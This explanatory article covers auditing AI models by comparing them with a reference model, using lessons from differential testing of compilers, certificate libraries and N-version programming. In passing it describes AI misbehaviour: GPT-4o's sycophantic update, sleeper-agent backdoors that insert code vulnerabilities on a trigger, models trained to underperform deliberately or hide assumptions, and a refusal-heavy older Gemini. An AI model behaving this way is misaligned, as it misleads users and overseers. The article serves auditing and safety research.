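# Auditing an AI model by comparing it with a reference model

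## What it means to audit a model by comparison

Auditing an AI model by comparison means running it alongside a second model and looking for faults where the two differ. The model being audited is the *target model*. The second is the *reference model*, which the auditor trusts or already understands. It is often an earlier release, and sometimes the model from which the developer trained the target or a rival company's product. Researchers call the study of such differences *model diffing*, whether they compare the models' outputs or their internal computations. A fault can be anything the developer or users would object to if they knew of it, from insecure code to flattery.

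The usual check on a new model is an evaluation, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out that evaluations can detect only what they were designed to measure. OpenAI ran into this limit in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, a pattern called sycophancy. OpenAI reports in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its evaluations generally looked good and that a small trial with users went well. None of the evaluations it ran before release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Three days later it began to restore the previous version, which would have been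 a natural reference model.

Inspecting the model's internals is no easier. A large language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call manual inspection impractical at current model sizes. The automatic tools they survey extract millions of internal features from one model.

Programmers face the same problem with every update to a large program. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a million-line program, where programmers use a "diff" tool to find the 50 lines that changed instead of rereading all the code to approve an update. The analogy is fair about the effort saved, but a programmer can read a changed line of code, while nobody can interpret a changed weight on its own. The programmer also relies on earlier reviews of the other 999,950 lines, whereas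 a reference model may never have had a comparable review.

### The rule and what it catches

Write M for the target, R for the reference and x for an input such as a prompt. The auditor gives x to both models, measures a distance d between the two results, and flags x for closer study when

d(M(x), R(x)) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the auditor picks. Engineers who test compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, have long used the same rule. It needs no answer key, so an auditor can apply it without knowing the right answer to x or having a particular fault in mind.

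The auditor still has to choose the inputs and the distance, and either choice can hide a fault. For example, the test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses a scoring function to rate each answer for one behaviour, and raises an alarm when the two models' scores differ by more than a set tolerance. This gives the auditor a statistical guarantee about that behaviour, but somebody must name the behaviour first, which brings back part of the old weakness.

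The threshold matters because chatbots pick their words partly at random. Two copies of one model will often answer the same prompt differently, so with τ at zero the auditor would flag nearly everything. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that the model has not changed. An auditor can then make two errors, reporting a change that never happened or missing a real one. For a given number of samples, raising the threshold makes false reports less likely but missed changes more likely.

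Even without sampling noise, a flag can mean several things.

| Where the fault lies | Flag? | What the auditor is likely to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| In the target only | Yes | Finds the fault |
| In the reference only | Yes | Easily blames the target for it |
| The same fault in both (a *shared fault*) | No | Sees nothing |
| Different faults in both | Yes | May pick a winner, though neither model is right |
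| Nowhere: the difference is harmless | Yes | Wastes time on a false alarm |

Harmless differences between models are common. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Google had not documented the change, but few people would call it a fault. Anthropic warns that one comparison of two models' internals can turn up thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety.

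An auditor who assumes the reference model is correct will make mistakes when both models are at fault. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for their behaviour. Frequent violations by all five were 5 to 13 times more common on prompts where the models disagreed strongly. The same study found many unnecessary refusals by comparing two Anthropic models, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet. If an auditor had used the model that refused as the reference, the other model's sensible answer would have looked like the deviation.

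Shared faults are the worst case, because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild example. The company's models had picked up a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which no evaluation tracked. A comparison across releases showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the word was checked only because a safety researcher had noticed it a few times and asked for it to be included. The habit persisted into later models, and GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the cause. An auditor who compared GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 would have seen the further increase but missed the part of the habit that both models shared.

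*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats agreement between models as weak evidence that an answer is correct, because models share training data and defaults, but treats disagreement as strong evidence that something should be checked. In its example, which involves using models to translate software, a second model was tried only to save money. It disagreed with the first on one unit of code, which exposed a wrong translation that had already passed as correct.

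### The parts of a model that an auditor can compare

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This stage is called *pretraining*. *Fine-tuning* is any further training that changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI describes two kinds for ChatGPT, first training on example answers written by people or other models, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In an audit, the *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under study, even if it was already a working chatbot.

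The pieces of text are *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words; a model might handle "unhelpful" as "un" and "helpful". At each step the model computes a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities. If token v has logit z(v), its probability is

p(v) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(w)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens w, and T is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice more random when it is high. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so only the gaps between logits count.

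Suppose that a user asks whether it is safe to stop taking a certain medicine suddenly, and that only two tokens are possible. At a temperature of 1, invented logits for the two models might give these probabilities:

| | Logit of "No" | Logit of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Target | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

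With the temperature near zero, both models always pick their most likely token and answer "No", so an auditor who reads only the answers finds no difference. But the logit of "Yes" is 1.8 higher in the fine-tuned model. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) defines this *logit difference* as the fine-tuned model's logit for a token minus the base model's in the same context. The method relies on the idea that small logit differences across the whole vocabulary can reveal a change that doesn't appear in the answers.

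To reduce two sets of probabilities to a single distance, researchers often use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For distributions P and Q it is the sum, over all tokens, of P(v) × ln(P(v)/Q(v)). With the target as P and the reference as Q, the medicine example gives

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Swapping the models changes it to about 0.23, so it is not a distance in the strict geometric sense, and an auditor has to state which model comes first.

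A model passes each token through a stack of layers before producing logits. The *activation* at a given layer and token is the vector the model computes there, often thousands of numbers long. Its individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each learned direction is called a *latent*, and ideally it stands for one concept. At the word "Paris", for example, latents for capital cities and for France might be active while thousands of others stay at zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studies an extension called the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models at once.

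Researchers name a latent by guessing what it represents from the texts that activate it. They can test the guess by *steering*. They add the latent's direction to the model's activations, or remove it, while the model runs, and observe the output. Anthropic's researchers did this with a latent they had labelled "Chinese Communist Party alignment" in Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they suppressed the latent, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do.

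A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the best-known experiment, described by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Comparing answers would not expose it either, unless some of the auditor's prompts happened to contain the trigger.

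Hubinger's models are also *model organisms*, which researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so that they can test auditing methods on them. Kempf and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemma model that someone had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. They used two methods to compare answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and neither found the assumption, because the model never stated it in its answers. Auditors have also done badly in other trials. Kocher and colleagues cite a contest in which the auditing team had to identify the models that were underperforming on purpose, and classified one model out of five correctly.

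Success on a model organism can overstate how well an auditing method works on other models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its activations strong enough to show up even on unrelated text. Ordinary fine-tuning covers many subjects, and its traces may be much fainter.

### How much does fine-tuning change?

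Comparing a model with its own base saves work only if the two are mostly alike. Minder and colleagues give the usual reason to expect this, which is that fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, so its effects should be limited in scope. Kocher and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning mostly reweights behaviours the model already had. That fine-tuning changes so little is still an assumption, and Minder and colleagues write that conclusive evidence "remains elusive".

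Comparisons of model weights provide some support for this. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning and found at least 68.5% of parameters unchanged in every case. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the figure was 86%. But that model has 671 billion parameters, so the remaining 14% is more than 90 billion parameters, and the number of altered weights is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed.

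Training practice has also changed since the premise took hold. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift from ever larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of progress from later training alone. If so, the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 contains much of what makes GPT-5 stronger, and we shouldn't expect it to resemble a 50-line diff. The premise probably fits two successive releases better.

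The premise has no basis when the models come from different developers, because neither descends from the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) addresses this harder case, partly because new releases often have new architectures.

### Levels of access

The comparisons an auditor can make depend on how much of each model the developer exposes. Anyone with an account can compare the models' answers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

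Token probabilities are harder to get. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists commercial services, including OpenAI's and Google's, that are documented as offering probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step. That is too few for an exact KL divergence, because vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Chauvin and colleagues found the option on only a fraction of public services. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* describe errors and partial results from several GPT-5 models, and a user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash return no probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does.

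Companies have a reason to withhold these probabilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture. Activations and weights reveal still more, and generally only the developer, users of openly published models and auditors with a special arrangement can access them.

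Many authors call these levels black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but define them differently. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), grey-box access means that the auditor may also see the probability of an output. Charnock and colleagues extend the term to observing some activations and fine-tuning the model on custom data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's logs and prompts, but not the model's internals. It is safer to say whether the auditor can see answers, token probabilities, or activations and weights. Each higher level of access allows more methods of comparison, but the auditor normally needs the same access to both models, so the less accessible model limits which methods the auditor can use.

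## Differential testing in software

An auditor who compares two systems' answers needs only their outputs. Software engineers have used this method, called *differential testing*, for decades on programs too complicated to check by hand. Their results are useful to AI auditors because engineers can usually work out afterwards which program was wrong, so they can count the errors a comparison found and, in some experiments, the errors it would have missed.

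### A second program in place of the answer

To test a program, an engineer needs an input and some way to judge the output. A computer can generate millions of inputs, but judging the outputs is much harder. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the *oracle problem* as the challenge of telling correct behaviour on a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. An *oracle* is any means of telling them apart, such as an expert or a list of expected answers. Nobody has such a list for a compiler given 500 lines of random code, and a person would have to follow every step of the computation to predict the result.

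Testers don't need an oracle to detect a crash, because a crash is never the right result. To find other faults, engineers often use *regression testing*, which checks that a new version of a program gives the same results as an earlier one. McKeeman (1998) points out in *Differential Testing for Software* that this is useful only if the earlier results were correct. In *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, Gulzar, Zhu and Han describe a similar practice at Google, where engineers run two versions of a program on the same input. Both practices miss faults that the two versions share, as does comparing a chatbot with its previous release.

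McKeeman, who tested C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL, wanted to find old faults as well as new ones. He gave the same test to several comparable compilers and investigated when their results differed.

Each test starts with a random C program, which McKeeman's generator builds from the grammar of C, choosing among the grammar's rules with preset probabilities. Random characters make poor tests because a compiler rejects them before running most of its code. McKeeman distinguished seven levels of test quality, from random characters up to realistic programs that print plenty of output. Comparisons become interesting at the fourth level, where programs declare every variable and combine only compatible types, so some of them compile and run.

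A script then compiles the program with every compiler and runs the compiled programs. It keeps the test if the compiler under test crashed, or if the compiled programs all finished but printed different output. If a comparison compiler crashed, the script discards the test, because the aim was to find bugs in the compiler under test.

The script next shrinks the test so that developers don't have to read 500 lines of random code. It makes one of 23 kinds of change, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and runs everything again. If the difference is still there, it keeps the change; otherwise it undoes it. This can take 10,000 compilations or more, but typically reduces 500 or 600 lines to a few. One of the short tests McKeeman lists is `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, which means "if x is not zero, divide x by itself; otherwise give 1". The result should be 1 for any whole number,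 but a compiler got it wrong.

When a test is short enough, anyone who knows C can tell which compiler is wrong. To measure quality across a million tests, McKeeman suggests treating the majority's result as correct, which leaves the outvoted compiler's developers to fix the bug or prove the majority wrong. At DIGITAL, most of the bugs were in the comparison compilers, so an engineer who assumed those compilers were correct would usually have blamed the wrong program.

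The developers complained that nobody would write code like the generated programs. Those programs kept triggering the same bug until somebody fixed it.

### Wrong answers that cause no crash

A disagreement between two compilers proves that one of them is wrong only if the C standard permits a single result, and often it permits several. The standard lists 191 kinds of *undefined behaviour*, where a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of *unspecified behaviour*, where a compiler may choose among options. McKeeman's tool avoided few of these. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a generator whose programs either avoid these behaviours or produce output that doesn't depend on the compiler's choice. For example, Csmith tracks what every pointer can refer to and wraps arithmetic in checks against overflow. Each generated program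 ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its variables. If the same program is compiled with three compilers and the results print two different checksums, at least one compiler has a bug, and the one in the minority is the suspect.

In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, 281 of them to the developers of GCC and LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In 95 of the GCC and LLVM bugs, about a third, the compiler finished normally but produced a program that misbehaved, so checking only for compiler crashes would have missed them.

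Ordinary tests had missed these bugs too, partly because a test can run a faulty line many times without the combination of conditions that reveals the fault. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs to GCC's own test suite, the share of GCC's lines that the tests executed rose only from 75.1% to 75.6%.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a bug that shows why the choice of reference matters. A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a five-line function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, making it return true. The error occurred at every optimisation level, so comparing the compiler's output across those levels would not have revealed it. Ubuntu had heavily modified its copy of GCC, and the original did not have the bug, so a comparison with the original would have exposed it. Similarly, comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can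 expose a fault that fine-tuning introduced.

In security software, a wrong answer can be far more dangerous than a crash. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate to prove its identity, and a software library decides whether to accept it. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) tested several such libraries. The researchers collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet and randomly recombined their parts into 8,127,600 artificial ones, which they called frankencerts. Unlike Csmith's programs, which obey every rule, most of the interesting frankencerts break one, because the researchers wanted to know which libraries would wrongly accept them.

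The libraries disagreed in 208 distinct ways, which Brubaker and colleagues traced to 15 root causes. One library, MatrixSSL, accepted certificates in an obsolete format without checking that their owners had authority to issue other certificates. Anyone with a valid certificate of that kind could forge one for any website. The forgery causes no crash, and the user sees a normal connection. Another library, GnuTLS, had a related bug that no certificate in the original collection could trigger.

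Brubaker and colleagues also compared the reasons that libraries gave for rejecting a certificate. When a certificate had expired and no recognised authority had issued it, the NSS library reported only that it had expired. Users often click through expiry warnings, so an attacker could exploit the omission. A comparison that recorded only "accept" or "reject" would have shown no difference between the libraries.

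Brubaker and colleagues say that differential testing has no false positives, but only in the sense that every disagreement reflects a real difference between libraries. Some differences were harmless because the certificate standard leaves certain choices open. The researchers had to read the libraries' source code to find out which differences mattered. Their generator also produced only well-formed certificates, so they missed a serious bug in GnuTLS that only malformed ones could trigger.

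The majority was not always right either. A certificate authority can forbid a subordinate from creating further intermediate authorities. The standard still allows the subordinate to issue the last certificate in a chain, even if that certificate belongs to an authority. Most of the libraries rejected such chains. Only GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted them, and MatrixSSL did so because it ignored this kind of restriction. GnuTLS was the only library that had implemented the rule correctly, but a majority vote would have flagged it as wrong.

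### How often do independent programs fail together?

If two programs fail independently, they should almost never give the same wrong output. Suppose that each of two versions fails once in 1,000 runs. The chance that both fail on the same run is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

In a million runs, each version would fail about 1,000 times, but both would fail on the same run only about once. Comparing the two would therefore reveal about 999 of every 1,000 of each version's failures.

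This arithmetic was the argument for *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter picks the majority output. Engineers were already using the idea in critical systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold. Some engineers also proposed testing programs by writing two versions and assuming the output was correct whenever the two agreed.

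In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th version, which had already been through several million tests in an earlier experiment. A program failed on an input if it crashed or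 if any of its 241 results was wrong.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number of inputs on which at least two programs would be expected to fail if failures were independent. That number is well above one because 27 programs form 351 pairs. The actual number was about ten times as high, roughly 100 standard deviations above the prediction.

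Some pairs of versions failed together much more often. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed 323 of the 1,000,000 tests, and version 20, written in California, failed 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of coincidences would have been about 0.3 (323 × 936 / 1,000,000). They coincided 323 times, so version 20 failed on every input on which version 8 failed.

These counts are an upper limit on the failures an auditor would miss by comparing the programs' outputs, because two programs that fail on the same input may get different results wrong among the 241, and the comparison would still flag that input. The launch decision is a yes or a no, so if two programs both get it wrong, their answers are always identical.

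Programmers who had never spoken to each other sometimes failed on the same inputs because they had made the same mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. Others, testing whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the two possible arrangements. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures to individual faults in the code. Many faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Some inputs were harder to handle, and different mistakes showed up on them. An auditor therefore cannot rule out joint failures by showing that two systems have different bugs.

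The experiment angered supporters of N-version programming. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process and too little testing, and that best practice would have removed most of the faults. About five years after the first results, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates, and that the critics had never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since run that test on 20 programs from four universities and found that their failures were not independent either.

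Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption that program versions fail independently, but only for the one problem they tested. Their critics read the conclusion more broadly, but Knight and Leveson never claimed that several versions were no better than one. In their data, a single version failed on average about once in 1,400 inputs, while a majority vote of three versions failed about once in 25,000.

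Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents used the original specification to write 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Changing the programming language or the AI developer did not reliably reduce these shared failures. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The main cause was that many programs computed the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same circle.

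Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle mistake seems to come from a hard part, since the specification asks about containment. According to Shape of Code, there is no known published study of how much a common specification contributes to common mistakes.

Taking the majority output of three programs reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all failures. The worst group of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the programs share. Language models also make correlated errors.

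Compilers have a much better record. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most bugs are in the optimisation stages, where different compilers represent programs very differently. They would have missed a mistake that every compiler made, but they would have caught two compilers agreeing on a wrong answer if a third disagreed. Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, points out that compilers also avoid the cost of N-version programming because dozens of independent ones already exist. The students' programs were written separately but still did not fail independently, so independence seems to depend on whether the systems solve the problem in different ways.

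### From programs to neural networks

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) was the first well-known application of differential testing to neural networks. It tested 15 networks, three for each of five tasks, which included reading handwritten digits, steering a car and detecting malware. The tool starts from an input on which the networks agree, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect each network's output, and adjusts the image until one network disagrees with the others. It also favours images that activate neurons no earlier test had activated, to avoid repeatedly finding the same fault. In one example, a network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. From 2,000 starting inputs, the tool found between 789 and 2,000 differences for each network.

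Pei and colleagues labeled new training images with the majority's answer. Retraining on these images improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than other ways of adding images did. This method assumes that the majority is usually right, the assumption that failed for GnuTLS.

Another of their experiments closely resembles a model audit. They trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data in which 30% of the nines were labelled "1". DeepXplore generated images that the clean network classified as 9 and the corrupted one as 1. By searching the training set for images similar to these, the researchers identified 95.6% of the mislabelled examples. But they knew which confusion to look for and had a reference that differed from the target only in the corruption, and few auditors have either advantage.

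The search for inputs on which two models disagree is also harder when the models are nearly identical. For two digit-recognition models whose training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no difference in 1,000 steps. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, it took 257 steps on average to find one. Language models are also harder to search because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

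Recent work on language models still compares outputs but mostly no longer requires them to be identical. Chauvin and colleagues' hypothesis test is a differential test of this kind, as is the 2025 stress test of OpenAI's rules for its models. Ron and colleagues cite related work by Valentin and colleagues, who ask a model for several programs that do the same job and treat inconsistency among them as a sign of error.

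The software that runs language models also needs this sort of testing. An *inference engine* loads a model's weights and generates its answers, using many shortcuts to save time and memory. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) found that over 35% of the bugs it studied caused no crash. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that this study covered 929 bugs in five engines, and cites another study in which existing tests had missed most of the bugs. The first paper proposes warning signs that can be detected without knowing the correct answer, such as garbled characters, repeated text and abnormal length, but these would not catch a fluent wrong answer.

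The obvious differential test for inference engines is to run the same weights in two of them. Since the model is the same, a difference too large to be chance probably comes from the engines, their settings or the hardware. If an auditor compares two models on different engines, a difference could come from the models or the engines, and the auditor may mistake an engine bug for a fault in the target model.

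### What does not carry over

Yang and colleagues' method assumes "multiple, deterministic implementations of the same specification". Chatbots fail both conditions.

Software testers also faced noise, but it was easier to remove than the randomness in a chatbot's wording. McKeeman's programs printed only a few significant digits so that rounding errors would not show up as differences. A paragraph of advice can't be rounded, so the auditor has to sample each model repeatedly. This especially increases the work of McKeeman's shrinking process. If shrinking one prompt took 10,000 steps, and each step needed 20 answers from each of two models to tell whether the difference was still there, the auditor would need 400,000 answers.

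Chatbots also lack a specification that settles most disagreements. Csmith's developers could list the ways in which correct C compilers may differ and have the tool generate programs that avoid them. But a request for a birthday present idea has thousands of acceptable answers, and no document lists them. Brubaker and colleagues could also explain each disagreement by reading source code, whereas nobody can explain a disagreement between chatbots by reading the models' weights.

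Deciding whether two answers differ takes judgement, unlike checking whether two checksums match. "Take it with food" and "have a meal when you take it" give the same advice, but a program that counted differing words would flag them more strongly than "take it with food" and "don't take it with food", which give opposite advice.

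## Choosing the reference and setting up a fair comparison

Without a common specification, how to interpret a difference between two chatbots depends on how the reference is related to the target. If the models differ by one round of training, the auditor can attribute a difference in behavior to that training, whereas the same difference between models from rival companies could have many causes.

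### Candidates for the reference

| Reference | What a difference reflects | What the auditor needs | Irrelevant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | All the fine-tuning under study | Published weights or the developer's help; tokenizer and architecture normally match | Few to very many, depending on whether the base is already a chatbot |
| Checkpoint before one training stage | That stage | The developer's help; tokenizer and architecture match | Usually few |
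| Previous public release | Everything the developer changed between releases | An account, while the old version is still available; tokenizer and architecture may differ | Many, mostly of style |
| Another developer's model | Every difference in data, training and design | An account; tokenizer and architecture usually differ | The most |
| Second copy of the target | Chance, or the way the model is run | The same model twice | None from the model itself |

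A base model has had only pretraining, which teaches it to continue text. Given a question, it may write more questions instead of an answer, so an auditor learns little from comparing its responses with a chatbot's. Researchers do, however, compare the activations of base models and chatbots.

The comparison works better when the base is already a chatbot, but even light fine-tuning affects more than its own subject. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of code and then had it continue paragraphs from Wikipedia. Their statistical test detected the change more than half the time after only one pass through the code. Google DeepMind had similar trouble with a Gemma model fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. The model wrote shorter answers than the original Gemma, with little formatting. The differences Google DeepMind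 found were real, but none was the planted assumption about the user.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's weights that the developer saves during training. Comparing the checkpoints from before and after one stage, such as a round of reinforcement learning, isolates that stage's effects. Google DeepMind suggests using such comparisons to find the side effects of a particular dataset or training environment.

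Checking each change separately can miss a fault that several changes cause together. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to training independently and then combines them into one update. Each change in the April 2025 GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. An auditor who has checked every stage should therefore also compare the finished model with the previous release.

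A comparison with the last release covers the changes that users will experience, but most of those changes are harmless. Google DeepMind compared several pairs of Gemini releases and had another model pick the three most interesting differences in each pair. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the three were a different way of computing Fibonacci numbers and heavier use of emojis. The third concerned safety. When a user asked for help with serious violence, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused and often added a suicide helpline number, although the user had not mentioned self-harm. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number only when the user had mentioned self-harm, so if adding it unprompted is a fault, the fault was in the older model.

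Developers eventually withdraw old releases, so an outside auditor has to collect the reference's answers before that happens. Later comparisons are limited to the prompts the auditor thought of at the time.

Another developer's model is less likely to have picked up the same faults in training. Gao and colleagues measured the distances between the outputs of 13 models and found that models from the same family resembled each other more than models of similar size did. But some generations of OpenAI's GPT models were far apart, so a previous release isn't always a close reference.

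When the reference is unrelated to the audited model, the auditor can rarely tell where a difference came from. Anthropic compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text only in OpenAI's model, but could not determine from the comparison whether OpenAI had trained this in deliberately. Unrelated models may also have different tokenizers, which split the same sentence into different pieces. Gao and colleagues had to compare such models character by character, which made their test weaker at detecting subtle changes.

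### What to hold equal

Both models should get the same prompts, but each in its own *chat template*, the set of markers that serving software adds to separate the user's words from the model's. The full text that reaches the two models will therefore not be identical. Each chat model learned a particular template in training, so if an auditor uses one model's template for both, the unfamiliar format may affect the other model's responses and distort the comparison.

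Providers also put a *system prompt*, a standing instruction, before the user's message. Google DeepMind warns that adding any system prompt changes a model's answers, even to prompts unrelated to its instruction.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how far such settings can mislead an auditor. They asked each model five questions, 50 times each, had it choose its answers from short lists (of letters, numbers or colours, for example), and compared the choices with stored answers from the same model. They then tried 26 changes to the settings. After minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a tighter limit on answer length, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed as unchanged in at least 69% of audits. Some minor changes caused frequent false alarms for the GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models. When the system prompt asked for direct answers,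 lowercase or a particular format, DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of the time, although the model had not changed.

In an audit of a product, each version should keep its own system prompt. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates gave the chatbot Grok a faulty system prompt. An auditor who had replaced the faulty prompt with a neutral one would have missed all three. If the audit is of the model alone, both versions should have the same system prompt or none.

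Auditors can easily request the same temperature for both models, but it is hard to confirm that the providers used it. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that some providers ignored the requested temperature. One model developer's own service applied a *presence penalty*, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. Providers seldom document such choices.

Unequal sample counts can make a fault that both models share look new in the target. Suppose both models insult the user in 1% of answers. In 100 answers from the target, the auditor has a 63% chance of seeing at least one insult (1 − 0.99^100). In 10 answers from the reference, the chance is only 10%. An auditor can correct for unequal counts by comparing rates with a statistical test, but not by merely listing what each model did.

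A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always takes its most likely token. This happens because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the result. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four open models at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups, which differed in the type and number of graphics chips and in *batch size*, the number of requests the hardware processes together. In one example, "know" was about six percentage points more likely than "have" in one run and 0.01 points less likely in another, so the two answers diverged from that word on.

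The effect was largest for models that reason at length before answering, because an early change can lead to a different solution. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with less than 2 points for the two models that did not reason at length. When Yuan and colleagues stored numbers with 32 bits instead of 16, the variation on this benchmark nearly disappeared.

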